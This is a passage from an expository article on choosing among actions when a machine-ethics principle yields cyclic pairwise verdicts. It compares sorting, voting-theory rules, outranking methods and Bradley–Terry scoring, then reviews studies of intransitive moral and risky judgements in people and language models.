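3. Treat the items in front and the items behind as two separate lists, and sort each in the same way.

With T, M and A, the result depends on the pivot. If the pivot is T, A goes in front of it and M behind, which gives A, T, M. Pivot M gives T, M, A, and pivot A gives M, A, T. Each action comes first with probability one third.

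A reversed pair is one that a list ranks against the verdict on that pair. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman proved in 2005 that, for any fixed set of strict verdicts covering every pair, quicksort's list has on average at most three times as many reversed pairs as the best possible ranking. The average is over the random choice of pivots.

*Ordering Tournaments*, a set of lecture notes from Northwestern University, proves this by counting three-way cycles. The argument can be put like this:

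1. Quicksort reverses a pair only if a third item forms a cycle with it and becomes the pivot while all three are in the same list. For each three-way cycle, let P be the probability that one of its members becomes the pivot while all three are together. When this happens, exactly one of the cycle's pairs is reversed. The expected number of reversed pairs is therefore the sum of P over all three-way cycles.
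2. The three members are equally likely to be the pivot, so each pair in the cycle has a probability of P/3 of being the reversed one.
3. Quicksort settles the order of each pair only once. For any one pair, the values of P/3 from all the cycles it belongs to therefore add up to at most 1.
4. Every ranking, including the best one, must reverse at least one pair in each cycle. Adding up the totals from step 3 over the pairs that the best ranking reverses gives at most the number of those pairs. The sum includes every cycle at least once, so it is also at least one third of quicksort's expected number.

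The guarantee applies to the whole list, but the robot acts only on the top item. All three lists for T, M and A have one reversed pair, which is the minimum, so no method could do better than quicksort by that measure. But quicksort still chooses at random between pressing a patient and accepting his refusal. Finding a ranking with the fewest reversals is a separate and harder problem.

Ailon and Mohri (2007), in *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification*, study a situation much closer to the Andersons'. A program learns a preference function from labelled pairs and then uses it to rank new sets of items, such as search results. They note that the function may contain cycles, and that the properties of the list from an ordinary sort are then "unclear". They compare quicksort's list with a true ranking, which for a robot could be the ranking an ethicist would give. Together with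 the earlier result, this gives three guarantees:

| Mistakes counted in quicksort's list | Compared with | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked against the learned verdict | The fewest that any ranking could have | At most 3 times as many |
| Pairs ranked against the true ranking | The learned function's own mistakes on pairs | At most twice as many |
| Unacceptable items ranked above acceptable ones, counted in pairs | The learned function's own mistakes of this kind | Equal |

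Suppose an ethicist would rank T first, M second and A third. MedEthEx's principle gets only one pair wrong, because it prefers A to T. Quicksort returns the ethicist's ranking a third of the time. Each of the other two lists has two pairs in the wrong order, so quicksort averages 4/3 wrong pairs, more than the principle's one but within the limit of two.

If only the best action counts as acceptable, the last row of the table implies that the average number of actions quicksort ranks above it equals the number that the principle wrongly prefers to it. For example, if A is best, the principle makes one such mistake, by preferring M. Quicksort puts zero, one or two actions above A with equal probability, which averages one. But A comes first only a third of the time, so a single mistake of this kind can make a robot that performs only the top-ranked action choose wrongly in most cases.

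This result requires a randomized routine. Ailon and Mohri prove that for a three-way cycle, any routine that always returns the same list can make twice as many mistakes as the learned function. For example, if the routine returns T, M, A and only A is acceptable, it ranks two unacceptable actions above A, while the principle wrongly prefers only one of them to A. Every other fixed list has the same problem for some division of the actions into acceptable and unacceptable.

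These guarantees don't transfer directly to the Andersons' systems. Ailon and Mohri assume that the learned function always prefers exactly one of any two items, but the eldercare principle leaves some pairs tied and others without a verdict. A programmer could settle those pairs by a fixed rule, but any mistakes the rule made would count as the function's mistakes. Random pivots could also make a robot that ranks its actions ten times a second behave erratically. If the top actions formed a cycle, the robot could switch between them several times a second although nothing around it had changed. A fixed sorting routine with a fixed input order avoids the switching, but then the order in which the programmer listed the actions determines which one the robot performs.

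## Rules for choosing from a set when preferences form a cycle

When preferences form a cycle, the action that a sorting routine puts first depends on the order of its input. Other rules choose using only the pairwise verdicts. Most come from voting theory, where cycles are an old problem because one majority of voters can prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that majorities can produce any pattern of pairwise verdicts, so voting theorists have looked for rules that work on every pattern. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, surveys the rules that use only which option beats which. The verdicts can come from a learned principle instead of voters. These rules don't address whether cyclic preferences are a mistake, which is the conclusion of the money-pump argument.

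### Four actions and six verdicts

In MedEthEx's cycle, trying again (T) beats a compromise (M), the compromise beats accepting the refusal (A), and accepting beats trying again. With only these options, no rule that treats the actions alike can single one out, because each beats one of the others and loses to the other. Adding a fourth action makes the rules disagree. Suppose the doctor could also accept the refusal and arrange nursing care that makes the patient much more comfortable but doesn't treat the infection (D), and that D scores (−2, 2, 1) on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Like M's scores, these extend scales that were designed for two actions.

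| Comparison | Differentials | Clauses met |
|---|---|---|
| T over M | (2, 2, −2) | 3 |
| T over D | (4, 0, −2) | 3 |
| M over A | (2, 2, −1) | 2, 3 |
| M over D | (2, −2, 0) | 2, 3 |
| D over A | (0, 4, −1) | 2, 4 |
| A over T | (−4, −4, 3) | 1 |

None of these comparisons meets a clause in reverse, so all six preferences are strict. They contain two three-way cycles, one through T, M and A and the other through T, D and A. The rules return very different results:

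| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The action that beats all others | none |
| Top cycle | T, M, A, D |
| Uncovered set | T, M, A |
| Most wins | T, M |
| Fewest reversed verdicts | T |
| Maximal lottery | T, M or A, each with probability 1/3 |

### A clear winner or no answer

Voting theorists call an option a Condorcet winner if it beats every other option in pairwise comparisons. MedEthEx's original procedure outputs the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise outputs nothing.

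The rule takes little computation. If a Condorcet winner exists, a single pass through the actions returns it. To find out whether one exists, a program therefore only has to check the returned action against any it wasn't compared with during the pass. For six actions, this takes at most nine comparisons in total.

In the example, every action loses to at least one other, so the Condorcet rule selects no action. It also selects none when two equally good actions beat all the rest, although either would be a fine choice. The other voting rules in the table pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so they matter only when there isn't one.

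### The top cycle and the uncovered set

The top cycle is the smallest group of actions whose members all beat every action outside the group. An action belongs to it if a chain of wins leads from that action to every other action. A program can find the top cycle by starting with the actions that have the most wins and repeatedly adding any action that beats a member. In this example, the program starts with T and M, adds A because A beats T, and adds D because D beats A.

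This rule keeps too many actions. Suppose we replace the fourth action, D, with W, which scores (2, −2, −1). W is as good as T on nonmaleficence and autonomy but four degrees worse on beneficence. T beats W, but W is still in the top cycle because W beats M, M beats A and A beats W. A machine that picked freely from the top cycle could therefore choose W and press the patient in a worse way than T would.

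The uncovered set contains the actions that no other action covers. One action covers another if it beats that action and everything that action beats. M covers D because it beats both D and A, the only action D beats. No action covers T, M or A, so all three remain in the set. In the variant with W, T covers W, so W is excluded.

With the Andersons' clauses, the uncovered set always excludes actions like W. Suppose x is at least as good as y on every duty and is strictly preferred to y. Under these clauses, doing better on a duty never makes an action less preferred, so x also beats everything that y beats and therefore covers y.

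When every pair has a strict verdict, an action is uncovered exactly when it can reach each other action in one or two wins. D fails this test because it needs three wins to reach M, through A and T. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) shows that, for m options, m − 1 verdicts are enough to prove that an option belongs to the top cycle or the uncovered set. For A, these could be A over T, T over M and T over D. They prove that A is in the uncovered set, but they are a poor justification for accepting the refusal because they omit that M and D both beat A.

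The uncovered set's main weakness is that it often leaves several actions to choose from. In the example, it still contains both pressing the patient and accepting his refusal. Brandt and colleagues report that if a coin toss decides each pairwise verdict among a large number of options, the top cycle and the uncovered set almost always include every option. A principle learned from ethicists should produce much more orderly verdicts than coin tosses do.

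Both definitions assume a strict verdict on every pair, which the eldercare principle doesn't always give. Brandt and colleagues describe a general remedy: settle the undecided pairs in every possible way, apply the rule each time, and keep every option it selects at least once. This suits missing verdicts well, because the robot keeps every action that might turn out to deserve selection. In the low-battery situation, charge and seek task tie, but warn wins whichever way the tie is settled.

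### The argumentation version of the eldercare robot

Liao and colleagues replace the sort with a set of arguments that attack one another. The construction has three steps:

1. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument for performing it. This argument assumes that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable.
2. Whenever p(a, b) is true, there is an argument that b's consequences are not acceptable. This argument assumes that a's consequences are.
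3. An argument attacks every argument whose assumption it denies. An argument against b therefore attacks the argument for performing b, and also any argument that relies on b to reject a third action.

The cautious way to decide which arguments to accept is to compute the "grounded extension". The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In the published situation, nothing attacks the argument for "warn", so the program accepts it and rejects the arguments for the other actions.

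With T, M and A, every argument has an attacker, so the program accepts nothing in the first round and the grounded extension is empty. Liao and colleagues also consider more permissive standards, which accept a set of arguments if its members don't attack each other and the set attacks all of its attackers. These don't help, because a set containing T would also need M to attack A, and T and M can't be in the same set because T beats M. The same problem arises for M and A, and adding D doesn't solve it.

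When every pair has a strict verdict, this method accepts only a Condorcet winner. If some action beats x, x can't beat it in return, so accepting x would require also accepting a third action that does. But either x or the third action beats the other, so the program can't accept both. The argumentation version therefore applies the same test that MedEthEx used in 2006.

Liao and colleagues define a solution as an action that comes first in some ordering, which gives the opposite result. In their example, they check only that each action in an ordering is preferable to the next. T, M and A have three such orderings, one starting with each action, so all three are solutions. When D is included, all four actions are solutions. In general, if every pair has a strict verdict, the solutions are exactly the members of the top cycle.

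The cycle has three solutions and no accepted actions, so it is another counterexample to the paper's claim that solutions and accepted actions are the same. The general proof assumes that the first action in an ordering is at least as good as all the others, which is false when the last action beats the first. For a robot, the empty set of accepted actions is more useful than the three solutions because it shows that the principle doesn't determine which action to take. But the robot still needs another rule to choose one.

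### Counting wins

Copeland's rule chooses the actions that beat the most others, usually counting a tie as half a win. T and M have two wins each, while A and D have one, so the rule returns T and M. It requires comparing every pair, which means fifteen comparisons for six actions.

The result depends on which other actions are on the list. When D is not on the list, T, M and A tie with one win each. Adding D eliminates A, even though T and M both beat D.

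Near-copies of an action cause a worse problem. If we add T′, a slightly less helpful way of trying again that scores (2, 1, −1), to T, M and A, then T and T′ tie with each other, both beat M, and both lose to A. A now has two wins, T and T′ have one and a half each, and M has one. Adding a second way to press the patient therefore makes the rule select A, in which the doctor stops pressing him.

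### Outranking methods

Multi-criteria decision analysis helps people choose between options they judge by several criteria, such as possible airport sites that differ in cost and noise. One branch of it, outranking methods, uses pairwise relations that need not be transitive or total. These methods first build the relation, then derive a choice or a ranking from it with a procedure designed for intransitive relations.

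Bernard Roy introduced the first well-known family of these methods, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In ELECTRE, an option outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough weight and it isn't too much worse on any single criterion. The second condition is called a veto. The Andersons' clauses work similarly. Under MedEthEx's clause 3, one action beats another if it is better on nonmaleficence and no more than two degrees worse on autonomy. This limit stops T from beating A.

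For the second step, early versions of ELECTRE look for a "kernel", a group of options that don't outrank each other, but where at least one of them outranks each option outside the group. A three-way cycle has no kernel, so these methods first merge the options in a cycle and treat them as equals. PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, instead ranks each option by its net flow, the total strength of preferences for it over the others minus the total strength of preferences for the others over it. If every preference has a strength of 1, this is wins minus losses. T and M get 2 − 1 = 1, while A and D get 1 − 2 = −1, so the order is the same as under Copeland's rule.

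In 1999, Salvatore Greco, Benedetto Matarazzo and Roman Słowiński published a method even closer to the Andersons' systems. A decision maker compares some pairs of options, and the program learns rules from these comparisons. Under a typical rule, a is at least as good as b if a's advantage on one criterion reaches some degree and its disadvantage on another stays within a limit. Such a rule is almost the same as one of GenEth's clauses.

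The first step differs in two important ways. When examples conflict, GenEth prompts the user to resolve the contradiction, while Greco and his colleagues use a mathematical tool called rough sets to separate what the examples consistently support from what they leave in doubt. Their method also learns rules for when a is *not* at least as good as b, so it can distinguish pairs that the examples count against from pairs that no rule covers. The Andersons' principle returns false for both kinds of pair.

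The second step differs more. Greco and his colleagues expect the learned relation to be intransitive, so they rank the options by a net flow score. When option A is compared with option B, A gains a point if some rule implies that A is at least as good as B, and another if some rule implies that B is not at least as good as A. A loses a point for each of these findings with A and B swapped. An option's score is its total over all the other options. The Andersons could keep their clauses and replace the sort with a similar score. Their robot's choice would no longer depend on input order, but it could still change if someone added a near-copy of an option to the list.

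### Fitting a score to each action

Another approach uses the pairwise data to give each action a single number. The most common model of this kind is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(a) is the score of a, the model says that the probability of preferring a to b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Fitting finds the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. Language model developers use this method to turn people's choices between pairs of answers into a reward for training. Sorting by these scores can never produce a cycle, but the comparisons may still contain one.

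Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the model fits exactly only if the odds on every pair are a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each option. The odds around any cycle must then multiply to 1, because each number appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the same condition using the logarithms of the odds, which must sum to zero. Suppose people prefer T to M, M to A and A to T by two to one each time. The odds multiply to 8, so no scores fit exactly. The model's best fit gives all three actions the same score, as it would if people were evenly split on every pair.

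The scores can contradict even a verdict that never varies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry scores rank options by their average win rate. If the data contain only one fixed verdict per pair, this becomes Copeland's rule. In the four-action example, fitting the model to one comparison per pair gives T and M equal scores, about 1.1 points above A and D. The model therefore gives a 75% probability that T is preferable to A, but under MedEthEx's principle, A is always preferable to T.

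The result also depends on how often the data include each pair, so whoever collects the data can decide the outcome without meaning to. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fitting procedure finds the closest approximation to the observed preferences, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Suppose the data include A versus T twice, and T versus M and M versus A once each. The fitted scores are then about 0.42 for A, 0 for M and −0.42 for T. The resulting ranking, A, M, T, agrees with the verdict on A and T but reverses the other two.

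Models with more than one number per option can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each option a list of numbers and calculates the preference between two options from their lists. This model preserves the information that a single score discards, but someone still has to decide how to choose when the preferences form a cycle.

### The ranking with the fewest reversed verdicts

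Another rule is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, since every ranking must contradict at least one when preferences form a cycle. In the example, this ranking is T, M, D, A, which reverses only the verdict for A over T. That verdict belongs to both three-way cycles. Reversing any other single verdict would leave at least one of the cycles intact, so no other ranking does as well.

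This is a special case of a method that John Kemeny proposed in 1959 for combining several voters' rankings. Kemeny's method chooses the ranking that disagrees with the voters' rankings on the fewest pairs in total, so reversing a large majority adds more disagreements than reversing a small one. As Madarasi (2026) explains in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, if all the majorities are equally large, the best rankings are those that reverse the fewest verdicts. This unweighted version, also known as Slater's rule, is the natural one for the Andersons' principle, whose verdicts have no assigned strength.

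Finding the best ranking by Kemeny's method is NP-hard: a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Computer scientists have known since 1989 that the problem is NP-hard in general, and since 2001 that it is NP-hard even with four voters. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proves the same for three. OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the key construction, Peters simplified the proof with the help of AI models, and a version in the proof language Lean confirms it. Madarasi proved the result independently. So if a machine ranked the actions separately by each of just three duties and then looked for the best compromise, the search could be intractable for long lists.

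Even finding just the top option under the Slater rule is hard. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, shows that this problem is among the hardest of those a computer could solve quickly if it could get the answers to many NP problems at once.

For a robot with six actions, a program can simply check all 720 rankings. Twenty actions have about 2.4 quintillion rankings, but the program can instead find the best ranking of each of the roughly one million groups of actions, using the results for smaller groups to rank larger ones.

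A more serious objection is that the rule reverses the best-supported verdict, A over T. That comparison is the antibiotic case from MedEthEx's training, and it is the only one of the six pairs that an ethicist judged. The other five verdicts are extrapolations, but the rule counts all reversals equally. The obvious remedy is to give training verdicts more weight. If reversing A over T counted as much as reversing three other verdicts, three rankings would tie for first place, none with T at the top: A, T, M, D; M, A, T, D; and M, D, A, T.

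Near-copies of an action can also affect which action this rule chooses. With T, T′, M and A, the ranking A, T, T′, M reverses only the verdict that M is preferable to A. Ranking either way of trying again (T or T′) first would reverse at least two verdicts, so A wins again.

### Drawing lots

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing at random between the actions, such that any action is at least as likely to lose to one drawn from the lottery as to beat it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, and if every pair of actions has a strict verdict, there is only one.

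Let t, m, a and d be the probabilities of T, M, A and D. An action's probability of beating the drawn action, minus its probability of losing to it, must not be positive:

- For T: m + d − a ≤ 0
- For M: a + d − t ≤ 0
- For A: t − m − d ≤ 0
- For D: a − t − m ≤ 0

Adding the first three lines gives d ≤ 0, so D has probability 0. The same three lines then reduce to m ≤ a, a ≤ t and t ≤ m, so the other three probabilities are equal and each is 1/3. For longer lists, linear programming can find the probabilities quickly.

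Adding a near-copy of one action doesn't change the other actions' probabilities in the lottery. If T′ joins T, M and A, then M and A keep a third each, and T and T′, the two ways of trying again, share the remaining third. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies a general form of this resistance to near-copies and also chooses a lottery for two groups of voters together whenever it would choose that lottery for each group separately. No rule without randomness has both properties. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) therefore recommends these lotteries for training language models on conflicting human preferences. A robot with a single learned principle has no groups of voters to combine, so the second property matters little. The uncovered set also resists near-copies, and it uses no randomness.

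The lottery's main defect is that it settles a moral question by chance, so two patients in the same situation could get opposite treatment. A robot could also keep switching between actions unless it stored its draw, as with randomised quicksort. Drawing lots can be fair when the options are equally good, but a cycle isn't evidence that they are. In this example, the cycle comes from the way MedEthEx encodes autonomy. The equal probabilities don't show that the actions are equally strong either, since M beats two of the other three actions and A beats only one.

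### Asking a person

When no action beats all the others, MedEthEx leaves the choice to a person. This is the only option here that can bring in information missing from the duty scores. A doctor who sees T, M and A together may notice that the patient's refusal is fully his own, and rule out T. The uncovered set would make a good shortlist to give that person, as long as the machine also showed the verdicts that form the cycle. With GenEth, the person's answer could become a new training case, so that the same problem wouldn't come up again.

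Asking the overseer takes time and requires someone to be available. For the eldercare robot, contacting the overseer is also close to "notify", one of the actions it is choosing between. If notify were part of the cycle, the robot would largely have made the choice by asking. Checking the robot's possible situations for cycles in advance would avoid this.

Asking several people can produce a new cycle, even if each of them ranks the actions consistently. A large enough majority on every pair prevents this. Suppose five ethicists each rank the actions, and at least four of them agree on each pair. A cycle among T, M and A would then need at least 12 votes, four for each of its three verdicts. But a consistent ranking can contain at most two of those verdicts, so the five ethicists can supply at most ten votes. With majorities of three out of five, a cycle needs only nine votes and can occur.

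## How often people and language models give cyclic pairwise judgements

Rules for choosing within a cycle matter only if cycles occur. The Andersons' dilemmas each have only two options, so they can't show how often cycles occur. But psychologists have looked for cycles in people's choices since the 1950s, and researchers now run the same tests on language models.

### Measuring intransitivity

The simplest measure is the share of triples (sets of three options) whose verdicts form a cycle. A triple contains three pairs, so if each verdict must favour one option, there are eight possible patterns. Two are cycles, so tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average. If people can also call two options equal, there are 27 patterns, and 14 are intransitive. In a test of this kind reported in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation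 Research*, 94 students compared the importance of different motives and violated transitivity in only 4% of triples on average.

Even a low rate of cyclic triples can cause problems for a machine. Six actions form 20 triples, so a rate of 5% means an average of one cyclic triple per set of six. The rate also doesn't show whether the cycles involve the best action. Suppose a principle ranks six actions strictly, except that the sixth beats the second. Three triples are then cyclic, but the first action still beats all the others. If the only exception is that the third action beats the first, just one triple is cyclic, but no action is unbeaten. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a more extreme example with 102 items, where reversing a single verdict creates one cycle or 100, depending on the pair.

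A cycle may also result from a careless mistake, so experimenters ask about each pair many times. The usual test is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, also chooses a over c at least half the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that this test can wrongly classify changing preferences as cyclic. They imagine an adviser who always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings on different days, and the order of the three places by distance differs for each building. Her choices are transitive every day, but when they are pooled across days, the majority choices form a cycle. In another example, an adviser passes the majority test even though no mix of rankings could produce that adviser's choices.

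| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Transitive majorities? | Possible mix of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | no | yes |
| Bob's adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | yes | no |

If Bob's adviser ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, the two rankings must occur together at least 80% of the time, so the adviser should choose A over C at least that often. In general, if choices come from a mix of transitive rankings, then P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1 for every three options.

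Experimenters also need to swap the order in which the two options appear, because order alone can produce either a consistent ranking or a cycle. Suppose a model always picks the option it reads first. If the questions are A or B, B or C, and A or C, its answers rank A above B and B above C. If the last question is C or A instead, its answers form a cycle.

### Tversky's experiments and their reanalysis

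Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles, not to estimate how common they are. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He showed each gamble on a card, with the prize as a number and the chance as a sector of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series, but the better chance when they were far apart.

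Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight whose answers fitted this pattern. These eight then chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of them had cyclic majority choices, and Tversky calculated that five of these six results were statistically significant. One participant chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the gamble with the best chance of winning over the one with the largest prize 85% of the time.

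In another experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and adjusted the applicants' scores for each one, based on the differences in ability that the student seemed to ignore. The majorities formed cycles in 31% of triples, more than random choices would produce. None of the students had noticed the cycles. After hearing the rule that Tversky thought he was using, one student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

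The eldercare principle contains a similar rule. In the cycle between readiness and good described earlier, a lead of two degrees on readiness doesn't outweigh a small loss of good, but a lead of four degrees does. Tversky's results therefore suggest that an ethicist might accept each verdict in such a cycle without noticing the conflict. They don't show how often this would happen, because he selected his participants and designed the options to produce cycles.

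Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the gambling data to test whether a changing mix of transitive rankings could explain each person's choices. Six of the eight participants violated the limits for such a mix, but the violation was statistically significant for only one. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updated prizes and two new sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 sets of results violated the limits significantly, both from the same student. In 107 sets of pooled data from other studies, they found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

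This is good evidence that stable cycles are rare even with gambles designed to provoke them. But a person without a stable ranking can also pass the test. Tossing a coin for every choice is enough, because an equal mix of all possible rankings gives 50% on every pair. In the new experiment, one student's answers formed cycles in 55 of 200 triples, slightly more than the 50 expected from coin tosses, and still didn't violate the limits significantly. A program couldn't learn a reliable principle from answers like these.

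The debate isn't settled. The reanalysis assumes that people draw a new ranking from their mix each time they choose. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) examines this assumption. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of Tversky's gambling task and find that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna with lotteries that form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each is more likely than not to pay more than the next. Butler and Pogrebna concluded that the cycles in people's choices came from intransitive preferences rather than noise.

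### People's moral choices

The most direct test for cycles in people's moral choices found no clear ones. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 28 people to compare violations of moral principles such as avoiding physical harm, fairness and loyalty. Everyone's choices were consistent with a single ranking plus noise, and also with a changing mix of rankings. However, a model that allowed only a little noise around a single ranking fitted poorly.

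This matters for GenEth, which records one verdict per case. Suppose an ethicist's ranking changes from day to day but is always transitive. She could prefer T to M on Monday, M to A on Wednesday and A to T on Friday, and the program would learn a cycle even though her ranking was never cyclic. Asking her about each pair several times would show that her verdicts change.

People can also be consistent when they choose from more than two options. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes a dilemma in which bombing civilians would shorten a war and save soldiers. Participants judged 21 scenarios and could choose a compromise between the two extremes. Many did, and their judgments met a standard of rational choice that rules out cycles. But these trade-offs involved only two quantities, both measured in lives, while the eldercare robot must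 balance seven duties.

Trade-offs between how many people are harmed and how severely are more likely to create cycles. Suppose you can save five people from a harm of severity 9, ten from one of severity 7, or twenty from one of severity 5. If you save the larger group when the severities are within two points, and otherwise prevent the worse harm, you will prefer saving ten to saving five, and twenty to ten, but five to twenty. Experiments suggest that people use shortcuts like this, and that doing so leads them to break principles of rational choice.

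Some people may also refuse on principle to let small harms add up. In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe a view on which preventing many cases of paraplegia can take priority over preventing one early death, but preventing any number of cases of toenail fungus cannot. An experimenter who finds a cycle in such trade-offs therefore has to work out whether it comes from a shortcut or a considered moral view.

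In trolley problems, adding options can change how people choose between the original two. *When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer, 2015) described a runaway train about to kill nine workers. When the only options were to do nothing or to push a heavy man in front of the train, 56% of participants chose to push him. Other participants could also choose from four actions that would save the nine by killing two, three, four or five people. Among those who chose either to push or to do nothing, 75% chose to push.

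The effect was larger in a follow-up, which asked about pushing as a yes-or-no question. Of those who saw this question first, 29% said yes, compared with 74% of those who had already seen the six-option version. An earlier experiment with different wording found no significant effect of adding options, possibly because 83% already chose to sacrifice the heavy man when there were only two options.

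The majorities in these experiments also suggest a cycle. Most people in the follow-up who saw the yes-or-no question first preferred doing nothing to pushing. In another two-option case, 86% preferred to divert the train onto a track where it would kill five workers rather than do nothing. But with all six options, 45 people chose to push and only five chose to divert the train. These results don't prove there is a cycle, because Wiegmann and Meyer didn't ask anyone to choose between pushing and diverting alone, and different people answered the different questions. But a system trained on the majority verdict for each pair could easily learn one.

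### Language models' moral judgements

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used seven moral principles, as in the experiment with 28 people, to test GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. For every pair of principles, each model read two short descriptions of violations and chose the morally worse one. The researchers used six groups of descriptions and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. They measured the probability that the model's answer would begin with "1" or "2", so they didn't need to repeat the questions.

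In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Random answers would do so in only about one set in 400. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, followed by DeepSeek with nine. But the models chose in line with one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. A mix of rankings could explain the answers in 13 sets.

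Swapping the order of the options changed a model's ranking, or which triples violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of descriptions, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of the seven violations. With the options swapped, it ranked the same act as the second least serious. Both rankings were transitive, so a test that used only one order would have missed the inconsistency.

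Averaging the answers hid much of this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Llama's averaged answers still violated transitivity in 11 of 35 triples, more than the eight or nine expected from coin tosses.

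The models faced a stricter test than people did, so these results are not good evidence that people are far more consistent. The tests on people allow for sampling error, so a person whose choices narrowly miss the limits still passes. The researchers read the models' probabilities directly, so even the smallest violation counted as a failure. All five models also answered without reasoning first, and the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would make their judgements more consistent.

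Other studies suggest that models' moral preferences depend on context. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) gave models scenarios with two or three options. With three options, GPT-4o preferred sanctity to authority in one combination of values but authority to sanctity in another. Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 had similar reversals between care and fairness. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) measured how often models favoured one value over another as a dilemma became more difficult. Gemini's rate of choosing loyalty over sanctity rose from 11% to 35%. Shifts like this aren't cycles, because the dilemma changes, but a program that pools verdicts from different stages of a dilemma could still produce a cycle.

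### Model size and other kinds of judgement

Some evidence suggests that larger models are more consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500. Cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% of triples for the largest, and they concluded that language models have coherent value systems. However, they averaged the answers from both presentation orders, and the results of Wasson and colleagues show that such averages can look consistent even when the separate answers don't.

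Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, found no consistent effect of model size on how often cycles occurred. They gave 20 openly available models five sets of gambles like Tversky's, written in six formats. Of the 6,000 triples, 330 (5.5%) were cyclic, and about two thirds of these cycles ran in the direction Tversky found in people. In one family, Llama 2, cycles became more common with size, from 5 in the smallest base model to 32 in the largest. Unlike the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, these gambles were designed to cause cycles, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers.

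Small changes to the questions also affected consistency. Models were transitive in 78% of tests when the chance of winning was a percentage and 70% when it was a fraction. Showing models their ten most recent choices reduced the average number of transitive sets from about 23 to 11 out of 30. A robot that used a language model to compare actions could therefore become less reliable if its prompt included its earlier decisions.

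Language models that judge text quality also give cyclic judgements. Developers often rank chat models by having a judge model compare each model's answers with a single baseline model's. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the choice of baseline can change the ranking. They also tried six prompt templates, but *ELSPR* (2025) reports that these brought only limited improvement.

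Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, propose asking each question in several wordings and discarding inconsistent patterns of answers before ranking. This makes sense for comparing chat models, because there are many questions and losing a few does little harm. For a robot facing one decision, though, the inconsistent pattern may be the only sign that its principle doesn't determine what to do.

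### Using a language model to sort

A language model can take the place of the learned principle in a sorting routine. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin et al., 2023) introduced this method for ranking search results. The prompt contains a query and two passages, and the model chooses the more relevant passage. The program then repeats the prompt with the passages swapped. If the model chooses the same passage both times, that passage wins. Otherwise, the two tie.

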